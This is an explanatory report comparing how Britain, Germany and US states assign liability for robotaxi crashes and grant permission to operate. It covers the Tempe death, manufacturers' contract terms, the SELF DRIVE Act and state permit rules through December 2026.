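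Applications for driverless passenger pilots opened in May, but no approval had been reported by early December. In August, Transport for London allowed Uber and the British developer Wayve to run up to 15 supervised vehicles for a year, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Paid rides began on September 3. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars hold ordinary private hire licenses, so a licensed driver sits at the wheel and remains legally responsible even while the software drives. A cyclist hit by one of these cars would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim, because a car that needs a human monitor is not "driving itself" under the 2018 Act.

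### Germany's keeper liability

Germany's Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's *keeper* strictly liable if the vehicle's operation kills or injures someone, whether a human or a computer was driving. The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle at its own expense and controls its use. The main defense is force majeure, an outside event so extraordinary that no care could have prevented it. A software error would not qualify. A victim's own carelessness can reduce the claim, sometimes to nothing. Keepers must carry liability insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

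The keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries is capped at €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated system was driving. The caps for property damage are €1 million and €2 million. If a driverless minibus left three pedestrians needing lifelong care costing €4 million each, their losses would total €12 million, which is €2 million over the cap. They could recover the rest only by proving that somebody was at fault, since ordinary fault-based claims have no cap.

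This system already worked without a driver, so the 2021 law on autonomous driving did not have to make a new party liable. The law added permission to operate Level 4 vehicles on public roads. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and a state authority approves the area where it will run.

The law also requires a *technical supervisor*, a human outside the vehicle who can switch off the automated driving system and approve maneuvers it proposes. For example, if a fallen tree blocks the lane, the vehicle stops and proposes to cross the solid center line, and the supervisor looks at the data and approves. Supervisors don't steer and don't have to watch every vehicle continuously. They are liable only for their own fault, and the keeper must insure them. The British counterpart is a licensed company rather than a named human.

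Germany also dealt with crash data earlier than Britain. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* notes that German law requires automated vehicles to record whether the human or the system was in control, while the British 2018 Act does not mention vehicle data. The record matters most for cars that share the driving with a person, since an empty robotaxi must have been driving itself.

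### The cyclist in London and Berlin

The example here is again the cyclist with the broken collarbone, with her loss kept at $80,000 so that the cases are comparable. In reality, she would probably receive less for pain in either country, and in London the National Health Service would treat her for free.

If a listed robotaxi turned across her path in London, she would have to show that it was driving itself, that it caused the crash, and what she lost. The car's video and her medical records would probably be enough. She wouldn't need the $150,000 of expert work that made her American design claim too expensive to be worth bringing.

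In Berlin she would have even less to prove, only that her injury arose from the vehicle's operation. Her health insurer would pay for treatment, and her employer would normally pay her wages for the six weeks she missed. Both could then reclaim those costs from the robotaxi's insurer, so her own claim might be mainly for pain and suffering.

Neither country guarantees a payment date, but motor insurers in both must respond to a claim within three months, with either an offer or reasons for not making one. An argument about whether her lights were on could delay and reduce the payment. But that would be a dispute about an ordinary crash, which lawyers and insurers routinely settle.

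The company that wrote the software is less certain to end up paying. Either insurer could pursue the developer, but it would generally have to prove a defect, and it has no more reason than a cyclist to spend $150,000 to recover $80,000. If the same turning error had injured twenty cyclists, an insurer could combine the claims, which an individual victim can't do, and the $1.6 million at stake would make the case worth bringing. New European Union rules, which cover products sold after December 9, 2026, should make recovery easier in Germany because they treat software as a product and relax the burden of proof in complex cases.

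If the insurer does not recover what it paid, it bears the cost and eventually passes it on to the fleet through higher premiums. When the fleet's owner also develops the driving system, as Waymo does, the cost falls on the right company. But if a taxi firm buys its cars from a developer, the taxi firm pays the premiums, and the developer has a reason to fix the turn only if its customers complain, negotiate or buy elsewhere. Both statutes are much better at getting victims paid than at making developers bear the cost.

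### Did clear rules bring the cars sooner?

Britain's experience suggests that doubt about who pays was not the main obstacle to driverless cars. Parliament passed the insurer-pays-first rule in July 2018, when the government was aiming for fully self-driving vehicles on the roads by 2021, as Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* noted at the time. By the time the 2024 Act passed, the target had moved, and Autonomous Vehicle International quoted the transport secretary as saying that the vehicles could arrive "as soon as 2026".

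In October 2026, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* reported that fully autonomous passenger services had yet to launch anywhere in Europe. Waymo, meanwhile, was providing about 500,000 paid rides a week in ten US cities, according to the trade publication TaxiPoint. It built that business under the unsettled negligence and product liability rules that would make the American cyclist's claim hard. A clear compensation statute was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for deployment. It may still have helped, and nobody can observe how Britain would have fared without one.

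The British delay had more to do with permission than with who would pay for a crash. For years, Britain had a rule on who would pay for a driverless crash but no workable way for a driverless car to carry passengers. *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a letter from a transport department official, confirms that the trial rules still require a licensed person ready to take control. Texas, by contrast, provided in 2017 for cars with nobody inside. In its case for the later legislation, published by UK Parliament, the British government cited "fundamental uncertainty" over who was responsible for safe operation and called it a barrier to deployment. The insurer-pays-first rule already existed by then, so knowing who would compensate victims had not removed the uncertainty.

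Germany complicates this explanation. It has had both strict keeper liability and a legal route for driverless vehicles since 2021, but it also had no fully autonomous passenger service when the London Assembly Transport Committee reported. A legal route can be slow or expensive to use, and a company must be ready to use it. Waymo developed its system in California and Arizona over more than a decade, with Alphabet's money, and it made sense to expand first to cities with similar roads. London is a harder place to start. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026) describes a medieval maze full of buses, cyclists and jaywalking pedestrians, and the committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply there.

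Popa says the Wayve cars had drivers for a legal rather than a technical reason, and the license that Uber and Wayve used did require them. But the driverless route had been open for less than four months, and a company whose software still needed supervision would have chosen the same license. The drivers' presence therefore doesn't show how much the law mattered.

The best argument for early legislation comes from private cars. In 2017, Germany allowed drivers to turn their attention from the road while a Level 3 system drove, and Mercedes-Benz began selling such a system there in May 2022, before it offered one in the United States. But the 2017 law mainly changed what a driver could lawfully do behind the wheel, since keepers had already been strictly liable for more than a century.

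## Did fear of liability delay driverless cars or change what companies built?

American lawyers have predicted for decades that lawsuits would keep automated vehicles off the road even if the vehicles were safer than human drivers. The prediction is only about injury law, so a delay caused by a missing permit would not confirm it.

### The forecasts

In 1993 the common view was that insurers would not cover advanced vehicle controls, such as adaptive cruise control, unless statutes limited tort liability. According to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, an essay in a transport newsletter, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith recalled this forecast and pointed out that 25 years of sales had proved it wrong. But driverless cars are a harder case, because those earlier systems left a human in charge, and drivers and their insurers kept paying for most crashes.

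Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, argued that manufacturers could face more liability even if automation made cars safer, because without a driver the manufacturer becomes the likely defendant in almost every crash that the car causes. They cited a federal study of 5,471 crashes in which the driver was the main cause of 5,096 and the vehicle the main cause of 130. Suppose an ordinary model has 1,000 crashes a year and the vehicle causes 24 of them, roughly the study's proportion. An automated version that prevents 90 percent of crashes still has 100. If the system causes 80 of those, the manufacturer faces more than three times as many claims as before.

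Marchant and Lindor also doubted that a good overall safety record would help much in court. The risk-utility test compares a design with a slightly better version of itself, not with a human driver. After a crash, an expert can nearly always find a small change that would have prevented it, and the cost of that change looks small compared with a death. When General Motors was sued over pickup trucks with fuel tanks mounted outside the frame, it argued that the trucks were as safe overall as most others. A Georgia jury still awarded $101 million in punitive damages, though an appeals court later threw out the verdict. Marchant and Lindor added that people get especially angry when a safety device hurts someone, a reaction psychologists call betrayal aversion.

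Manufacturers could raise prices to cover the claims, but Marchant and Lindor thought buyers would not pay enough because people undervalue reductions in future risk. This seems too pessimistic, because an owner whose manufacturer pays for crashes should need less insurance and could put the savings toward the car. The problem is also much smaller for fleets. A taxi company that employs its drivers already pays for their negligence, so replacing them with software doesn't move the cost to anyone new. Liability should therefore hold back cars for private buyers more than robotaxis. Robotaxis did come first, but they could also carry expensive sensors and stay in areas the company knew well.

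Villasenor (2014), in a paper for Brookings, argued that manufacturers did not need broad new protection from liability. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, saved more than 2,200 lives from 2008 to 2010 without raising legal questions that courts could not handle. He expected product liability law to adapt again, and favored only narrow statutes, such as one protecting a carmaker when another company installs an automated system in its car. He also cited insurance data on Volvo's automatic braking, which was associated with 33 percent fewer bodily injury liability claims on one model and 18 percent fewer on another. The savings from fewer claims went mostly to human drivers' insurers, so they don't resolve the concern about who pays when there is no driver.

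Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, called manufacturers' fear of liability one of the greatest roadblocks to faster deployment. They argued that an automated car can be blamed for crashes it did not cause, because its sensors are so good that a lawyer can say it should have avoided almost any crash. In their example, the *Nilsson* case, the police reported that the motorcyclist, who was riding between lanes, was entirely at fault, but GM still settled on terms that his lawyer called satisfactory. They also expected punitive damages to become larger and more common.

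### Looking for the delay

Good evidence that fear of liability delayed driverless cars would be a company cancelling a working product because of its legal exposure, an insurer withdrawing coverage, or a company blaming liability in a filing for a missed launch. Companies often keep such reasons private, so a lack of announcements proves little. Most of the cases that did become public have other explanations.

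The closest example of a cancelled product is Audi's Level 3 system for traffic jams, which the company presented in the A8 sedan in 2017 and gave up on selling in 2020. Audi's stated reason was that regulators had no rules under which they could approve it, though the company may also have worried about responsibility for crashes. Mercedes-Benz got its own Level 3 system approved in Germany soon afterwards. When Mercedes left that system out of the updated S-Class in early 2026, press reports attributed the decision to high costs and weak demand.

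Insurers have been willing to cover the largest robotaxi fleet, Waymo's. Each vehicle carries $5 million of liability coverage, according to *Trial Lawyers Lobby Against Autonomous Vehicles*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. A small company may find coverage harder to buy. Changing Lanes describes the insurance market for citywide robotaxi services as thin and dominated by specialist insurers.

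Company filings are weak evidence of whether fear of liability changed companies' decisions. Tesla has warned investors in annual reports that it generally self-insures against product liability claims over its vehicles, so it would probably have to pay any award from its own funds. Tesla therefore knew about the risk and kept selling. But companies list almost every risk they can think of in these filings, so a warning doesn't show that it led managers to change a launch date.

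Waymo's growth is the best evidence against the view that fear of liability would hold back driverless cars. When Marchant and Bazzi wrote, Waymo had recently begun charging for rides in a Phoenix suburb and still kept a human in the driver's seat of most cars. It has since grown into a large driverless service, though liability rules have hardly changed. If fear of juries had been the main obstacle, it is hard to see why that fear would have eased. Better software and permission to operate in more cities explain the growth more easily.

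Fear of liability could still have caused some delay. A manager who fears a $100 million verdict might test for another year, and nobody outside the company would know. If the software was more dangerous than the drivers it would replace, that delay is what liability is supposed to produce. None of these cases shows a company shelving a car that was ready for fear of juries. The forecast about punitive damages has been more accurate, since the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* awarded $200 million in punitive damages, but that case involved driver assistance.

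### What the companies' contracts say about blame

Liability probably influenced how companies assigned responsibility in their contracts more than whether the cars arrived. Changing Lanes reports that Waymo accepts liability for how its system drives and is the legal operator in every market, including Austin and Atlanta, where Uber looks after the cars. An injured person therefore has one obvious company to claim from.

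Waymo deserves only limited credit for this, because its passengers have no controls to use and so it has nobody in the car to blame. Its more revealing decision came earlier, when it was still a project within Google. Employees tried a highway system that required them to take over when needed, and cameras showed some of them napping or putting on makeup. The project dropped that approach and set out to build a car that would never need a driver's help. The company said it made the change for safety, but it also gave up the legal advantage of having a human who was supposed to be watching.

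Tesla kept that advantage in the cars it sells. The owner's manual for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) makes the driver responsible for the car's speed and control whether or not the feature is on. Tesla's purchase agreement sends disputes to binding arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury, and bars customers from joining class actions.

The driver of a car with a driver-assistance system is in charge of it, and that can save the manufacturer a lot of money. In Benavides, the driver's share of the blame reduced the compensatory damages Tesla owed by about $86 million. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to keep requiring supervision even after its software has become quite good. That reason can't be overwhelming, because Tesla has also started a robotaxi service in Austin, where it loses that defense once nobody is supervising.

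Mercedes seemed to take the opposite position. In March 2022, its executives told the magazine *Road & Track* that the company would accept legal responsibility for what a car did under Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. The magazine concluded that drivers would not be liable while the system was on, and other outlets repeated this. In September 2023, the engineer Philip Koopman pointed out that Mercedes had promised only to accept responsibility for product defects, which the law already required, and had not agreed to pay as a negligent driver would.

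The American subscription terms of March 2024, which Changing Lanes quotes, are less generous still:

- The driver must be ready to take over and remains responsible for their own actions at all times.
- Mercedes limits its liability for every kind of claim, including negligence and product liability.
- The customer's insurance pays first, and the insurer gives up its right to recover the money from Mercedes.
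- The customer must go to arbitration and may not join a class action.

These terms don't bind a cyclist whom the car hits, because she never signed them. She could still sue Mercedes over a defective design. But if the driver's insurer pays her, the terms are meant to stop the insurer from recovering the money from Mercedes, which a British insurer could do. Drivers would then bear the cost through their premiums.

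### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across an unlit road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver Uber paid to watch the road, was watching a television show on her phone.

Marchant and Bazzi thought that an ordinary driver would probably have hit Herzberg too, because she was crossing in the dark away from a crosswalk. But the Uber's lidar, a laser sensor that works at night, detected her about six seconds before the crash, which was enough time to stop. Uber had disabled the car's automatic braking. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the software kept changing its classification of her and could not recognize a jaywalking pedestrian. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision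 of its safety drivers as contributing factors.

Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives within two weeks. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern the *moral crumple zone* in 2016. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human with limited control absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Koopman used the phrase to criticize Mercedes because its terms leave room to blame the driver when the software fails.

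The term fits Tempe only partly. It is hard to stay attentive while watching a car that rarely needs help, and Uber had made it harder by cutting the crew from two people to one. But Vasquez did choose to watch a show. And although the criminal blame fell on Vasquez, Uber paid the family over the civil claim, so someone looking only at the prosecution would underestimate what liability law did.

The crash also shows that delay can have little to do with a damages claim. Uber kept its test cars off public roads for about nine months, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. The family's claim ended long before either the pause or the suspension did. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

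### Does accepting liability show that a car is safe?

Changing Lanes argues that regulators should treat a company's willingness to accept liability as a test of safety. Regulators may not be able to judge whether a neural network is safe, but they can see whether a company will pay for the harm its cars cause.

The reasoning works well in a simple case, where the state can tell a safer company from a more dangerous one without inspecting their software. Suppose two companies each plan to drive 100 million miles a year, and an average injury crash costs $500,000. One company's cars would cause 50 such crashes a year and the other's would cause 500. A permit brings in $100 million a year before crash costs, and the state grants it only to companies that will pay for every crash they cause. The safer company expects to pay $25 million a year and applies, while the other expects to pay $250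 million and does not.

In practice, a company's promise to accept liability is informative only if it costs the company money. A robotaxi company that agrees to pay for injuries caused by defects is promising little beyond what the law already requires. The promise would mean more if the company also agreed to pay without proof of a defect, because it would then owe money to people like the cyclist with the $80,000 injury, whose claim is currently too expensive to bring. A promise also means little if the company could never pay, as when a startup with $20 million accepts $250 million of liability, so the state would have to require insurance as well.

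Rich companies would also find the test easier to pass. Alphabet could survive an award the size of the one in Benavides, while a small company with equally safe cars might not. Changing Lanes gives two answers to this objection. One is that the 1993 forecast was wrong and companies of all sizes sold the new systems. The other is that small companies do better with responsibility they have accepted in advance, which they can insure, than with unpredictable jury verdicts.

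The second answer is only partly right, because a victim who has no agreement with the company can still ask a jury to decide how much it must pay, including punitive damages. Some states don't allow insurance against punitive damages. A company's willingness to accept responsibility therefore depends on its wealth and appetite for risk as well as on safety.

The examples so far are suggestive but too few to settle the question. Waymo accepts liability, and Marginal Revolution reports that it has had 94 percent fewer serious injuries than matched human driving over more than 220 million miles. Changing Lanes offers Tesla as a contrast, counting 15 reported crashes in about 800,000 miles of its Austin robotaxi service through mid-March 2026, a rate about four times Tesla's own benchmark for human drivers. Fifteen crashes is a small sample, and the reports include crashes that other people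 caused. Volvo is an awkward case for the theory because it promised in 2015 to accept full liability whenever one of its cars drove itself, but ten years later it still had not sold a car that could.

Journalists believed for a year and a half that Mercedes had accepted liability, so outsiders can't always tell acceptance from refusal without reading a contract closely. Changing Lanes proposes that state motor vehicle departments write the promise to accept liability themselves and make it a condition of the permit. It says that no jurisdiction has adopted this rule. If one did, a company that refused to sign couldn't operate because it lacked a permit, even though the condition was about liability.

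### Preemption, arbitration and the right to sue

Congress has been having the same arguments since 2017, when the House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act almost unanimously, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress’ belated best shot to save American lives and prevent injuries* (2026). The bill died in the Senate, where senators had their own version, AV START. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, came close to accepting AV START. Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support* reports that the association said on a Monday that it could support one section's language on arbitration and preemption, but opposed the bill later that week, saying that changes elsewhere in the bill would harm consumers. People following the bill had thought the association's support critical to winning Democratic votes.

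Arbitration matters to people who have a contract with the company, so it could affect an injured passenger but not the cyclist. A robotaxi passenger who accepts an app's terms may have agreed to a private hearing with limited access to the company's documents and hardly any right of appeal. In a 2023 letter, *Lack of consumer protection from forced arbitration clauses in SELF DRIVE Act*, a coalition of groups asked the House to protect people from forced arbitration clauses.

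If federal law preempted state injury claims, a manufacturer that had met the federal requirements could defeat a lawsuit even if its design was unreasonable. A bill can instead preempt state permits and leave injury claims alone, as the newest SELF DRIVE Act mostly tries to do.

### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, announced a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, which received a hearing in January 2026. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explained that the draft would have stopped states and cities from restricting vehicles whose manufacturer had prepared a suitable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) supported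 the draft as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had "grave concerns" about how much authority the draft would give the federal government.

In February, Bilirakis (2026) offered a House subcommittee a revised text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390*. It would forbid the sale of an automated driving system without a safety case, and no state could ban a system that had one. The manufacturer would have to give federal regulators the safety case on request, but would not have to wait for anyone to approve it. States would keep control of traffic law, registration, insurance, and aspects of vehicle operation unrelated to the automated system's design or performance. A state permit that depends on how well the software drives would be at serious risk of being overridden by federal law.

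The bill treats injury claims differently. Under Bilirakis's text, preparing a safety case "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". The cyclist could therefore still argue that the car should have braked sooner, and the company could not win merely by producing its safety case.

Her claim could still fail, because the plaintiff in *Geier* lost despite a similar clause. A robotaxi company might argue that the SELF DRIVE Act lets manufacturers choose a braking design, as the airbag standard let them choose a restraint. That argument seems weaker than it was in *Geier*, since the bill requires a safety case without setting out several acceptable designs, but a court would have to decide. The bill does not mention arbitration, so it would not change the passenger's problem.

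Other proposals would go much further in protecting companies. In May, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) published the text of an amendment that would reverse the existing clause for all vehicles. Nobody could then sue a manufacturer at common law for failing to exceed a federal safety standard. The amendment would give makers of robotaxi software little protection today, because no federal standard tests how well software drives, but it could give them a lot once one exists. *Ralph Nader to Uber* (Walford, 2026) describes another amendment that would shield ride-hailing companies from some suits over crashes by drivers on their networks. Its sponsor, Representative Vince Fong, says required insurance takes up about a third of a ride-share fare in California. Nader, the consumer advocate whose 1965 book led to federal car safety standards, says the amendment lets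 Uber avoid accountability.

The committee's truck bill, by contrast, would normally give the manufacturer of a driverless truck the duties of a human driver, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*.

### Are trial lawyers blocking the cars?

The trial lawyers say they want to keep companies accountable. Their association has asked lawmakers to make a specific company responsible for safe driving, ban forced arbitration, and preserve existing legal rights, according to Advocate Magazine's *Transportation issues take center stage in Washington*. They also argue that lawsuits uncover facts that regulators miss. The best example is GM's faulty ignition switch, which became a national scandal after a lawyer for one victim's family had the part examined. On behalf of Maryland's trial lawyers, Hinkle (2026), in *Testimony SB 909 / HB 1295*, opposed the drafted version of a state bill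 on fully autonomous vehicles, but labeled the testimony "Favorable with Amendments".

Critics say trial lawyers are protecting their income. In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) calls the industry that profits from crashes the biggest obstacle to widespread adoption of safer cars. Marginal Revolution says the trial lawyers' association has lobbied against autonomous vehicle legislation for nearly a decade while tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads every year. The blog favors requiring insurance on every car and letting insurers pressure manufacturers, and it describes Britain's rule that insurers pay first as roughly the right system.

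Lawyers do have a conflict of interest, because if robotaxis prevent most crashes, they will also eliminate most of the fees that lawyers earn from crashes. But the British rule only moves the product liability claim from the victim to the insurer, so it is an odd choice for someone who thinks product liability is useless for safety in this field.

"Blocking" is also too strong a word, because Waymo reached ten cities without any of these bills. A federal law would matter most in states that still don't let driverless cars operate, and for vehicles without steering wheels. If the trial lawyers have slowed deployment, they did it mainly by helping to defeat a law that would have overridden state restrictions. Permits would then be the direct cause of the delay, and liability would be the reason the lawyers opposed the law. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous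 Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported resistance from unions as well.

The 2026 bill has much less support than the one from 2017. The subcommittee advanced it on February 10 by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted no, although she still expected a bipartisan law eventually. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), a law firm's June alert about the truck bill's committee vote, reported that the full Energy and Commerce Committee had not reached bipartisan agreement. The committee's leaders hoped to add the SELF DRIVE Act to a larger transportation package, and the Senate was reportedly preparing its own bill. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood* (2026), still listed the House bill in committee in August. Bills that have not become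 law lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

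## What decides where robotaxis may operate?

Without a federal law on automated vehicles, robotaxi companies need permission state by state. On February 19, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City. Five days later Waymo opened driverless service in Houston, Dallas and San Antonio, as Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026) reported. The different outcomes reflect state law more than technology, since Waymo's software can't have changed much in five days.

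In New York, permission decides where robotaxis run more than technical readiness does. This is only partly true in Texas and California.

### New York and Texas in February 2026

New York Governor Hochul's plan would have let cities such as Buffalo and Albany opt into driverless pilots. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles would have set the terms, and each company would have paid a $1 million fee. When Hochul withdrew the plan, her office said that "the support was not there" and did not say that the cars were unsafe (Reuters, *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal*, 2026).

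New York City has also shut out robotaxis. In August 2025, Waymo got a permit to test there with a trained specialist behind the wheel. The city let the eight-car pilot expire on March 31, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani showed no eagerness to revive it, according to the opinion piece *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (Zipper, 2026). Jefferson (2026) reported in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* that in September no company had approval to run a driverless service anywhere in the state.

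Still, the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Waymo had prepared the Texas launches for months, and nobody knows how soon it could have handled a Buffalo winter. Texas had also allowed cars with nobody inside since 2017, more than eight years before its three biggest cities got the service. Even then, Waymo limited itself to zones of 25 to 60 square miles. Houston covers roughly 640 square miles, so the largest of these zones would fill less than a tenth of it. Waymo, rather than state law, set those limits, presumably according to what its cars could handle and how many it had.

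A robotaxi service needs legal permission and a working system. For most of the past decade almost nobody had a working system, so permission had little effect on where people could ride. Once Waymo could open in three large cities on one day, the law became a much better explanation for why it did not operate in other places.

### How a company gets into California

California's DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026 and calls them the most comprehensive in the nation. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company that wants to run robotaxis in the state must first test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver in the car. It then needs a separate permit to test for another 50,000 miles without one. It can apply to deploy its cars commercially only after completing both stages.

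The mileage requirement is easy to meet. Twenty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would complete a stage in 25 days. Companies with test permits drove more than 9 million miles in California in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Meeting the requirement is also weak evidence of safety. There is roughly one death per 80 million miles driven on American roads, so even a system ten times as deadly as human drivers would have about a 99 percent chance of finishing both stages without killing anyone.

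The safety case is more demanding. According to the law firm Covington, the case must cover at least 14 areas that the DMV has identified, and the department will evaluate its substance, with outside experts if necessary. The SELF DRIVE Act now before Congress would require no such approval.

California officials have a lot of discretion. Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must give public notice and find that the company's testing shows no "unreasonable risk" of an accident or injury. The rules do not define "unreasonable", so two careful officials could read the same safety case and disagree.

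The startup must also meet a financial responsibility requirement by showing that it could pay a court judgment. A company with plenty of insurance can still fail to get a permit.

A deployment permit limits a service to certain cities, hours, weather and speeds, which the DMV sets out in its list of permit holders. One entry from 2025 named more than two dozen places, from Bell to West Hollywood. A company needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, including a change to the days of the week it operates. Covington warns that each modification brings more mileage, safety-case and documentation requirements, so a company may have to wait to enter a new area even when its software is ready.

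After deployment, the police and the DMV have several ways to respond to bad driving. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, officers have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which it must answer within 72 hours. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, keep its cars off the road in certain weather, or suspend or revoke its permit.

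Even with a DMV permit, the startup could not yet sell rides. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger services separately, and the April rules did not change its requirements. A robotaxi company therefore needs the DMV's approval for the driving and the commission's approval to carry paying passengers.

In California, it is often hard to tell whether the law or the technology limits where robotaxis operate. If a startup's cars can't drive safely in fog and the DMV prohibits them from doing so, both keep the cars off foggy streets. Governor Hochul's withdrawal in New York was different because no agency had first examined what the cars could do.

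### What Texas asks for

Texas had no permit system for driverless cars until May 28, 2026, when Senate Bill 2807 began requiring companies to have authorization from the Texas DMV to carry passengers or goods commercially with no human driver. A company must state that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data, meet federal standards and stop safely if the driving system fails. It must also confirm that it has insurance and give the state a plan to help emergency crews deal with the vehicles.

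Texas doesn't require a minimum mileage or a safety case. The state mostly relies on the company's own statements at the start, and can restrict or suspend the authorization later if the vehicles endanger the public. Cities can't add their own rules because the 2017 statute gave the state sole authority over the subject.

Tesla's choices show how much the difference between states' rules can matter. It has run robotaxis in Austin with no human on board, while its ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area has used human drivers. By early 2026 it had not applied for the California permits it would need to test or deploy cars without a driver. This comparison is in some ways better than the one between New York and Texas, because California did offer a legal route to driverless service.

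But Tesla's decision to start in Texas doesn't show that California kept out a car that was ready. Tesla may have expected its software to fail California's review, or it may have disliked the reporting duties. Either way, it started where it had to prove the least. The new Texas law also applies to Tesla's Austin service, so the company now needs state authorization to run driverless rides there.

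Nevada controls the size of a fleet more directly. In August 2026, its Transportation Authority granted Tesla, Uber and Waymo permits for commercial robotaxis in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. *8,000 Robotaxis Permitted in Nevada* (Herger, 2026) gives the combined limit as 8,000 vehicles. *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026), published a day earlier, reports that Tesla was granted 10 cars, with a speed limit of 45 miles an hour and no airport pickups. Most likely, Tesla has to start with a small fleet but can expand it later under a much higher limit. If so, the number of Tesla robotaxis in Las Vegas next year will depend partly on how well the first 10 perform.

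### The map in December 2026

Waymo's network has grown since the summer, when it served ten US cities. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counted 15 metro areas in November, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gave the company's own figure as 13 operating areas. The totals may differ only in how they group neighboring cities. The main places are these:

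| Place | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles | Driverless rides under state permits; Waymo barred from freeways |
| Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio | Driverless rides; state authorization needed since May |
| Phoenix, Miami and Atlanta | Driverless rides |
| Las Vegas | Commercial permits for Tesla, Uber and Waymo since August |
| New York State | No driverless service permitted as of September |
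| Washington, D.C. | Bill to allow driverless taxis failed in November |

Where robotaxis operate depends on more than technical difficulty. San Francisco has steep hills, fog and crowded streets, yet it got robotaxis years before flatter, easier cities. Waymo and Cruise had their engineers there, and California had a permit they could apply for.

### Who keeps robotaxis out

On November 12, a District of Columbia council committee killed the bill to allow driverless taxis (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). A version discussed in July would have limited the number of robotaxis and charged operators 15 cents a mile to discourage them from letting empty cars circle. At that rate, an operator would owe $30 a day for a car that drives 200 miles. The local Teamsters president opposed even this restricted version, saying it would come at the expense of professional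 drivers.

By July, bills on automated vehicles had also failed in Illinois, Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington State, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*. Axios gives unions much of the credit for these defeats. It also describes a New Jersey bill that would require at least two sensors besides cameras. The bill would effectively ban Tesla's robotaxis, which use only cameras, but not Waymo's.

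When a robotaxi bill fails, any existing state ban on cars without drivers stays in place. In states without such a ban, companies may be able to continue without new rules. Companies were already testing robotaxis in Minneapolis, Portland and New Orleans when those cities began working on their own ordinances.

In New York, the drivers' objection was mainly about jobs. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 taxi and rideshare drivers, opposed Hochul's plan even though it excluded New York City. Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion* reported the alliance director's argument that drivers who lost work upstate would come to the city to look for it. It is reasonable for taxi drivers to worry about this, but better software would not resolve the problem, because a safer robotaxi would probably take more work from them.

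Rival companies also try to shape these rules. Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says 'Way-No' to Driverless Cabs* (2026) reported that the Independent Drivers Guild, an Uber-supported group, welcomed the withdrawal and backed a bill to ban robotaxis across New York. Uber itself offers Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta and holds one of the Nevada permits. But according to Axios, Uber wants laws that require networks to mix robotaxis with human drivers. Such laws would favor Uber, which already has human drivers, and would make it harder for Waymo to operate without Uber.

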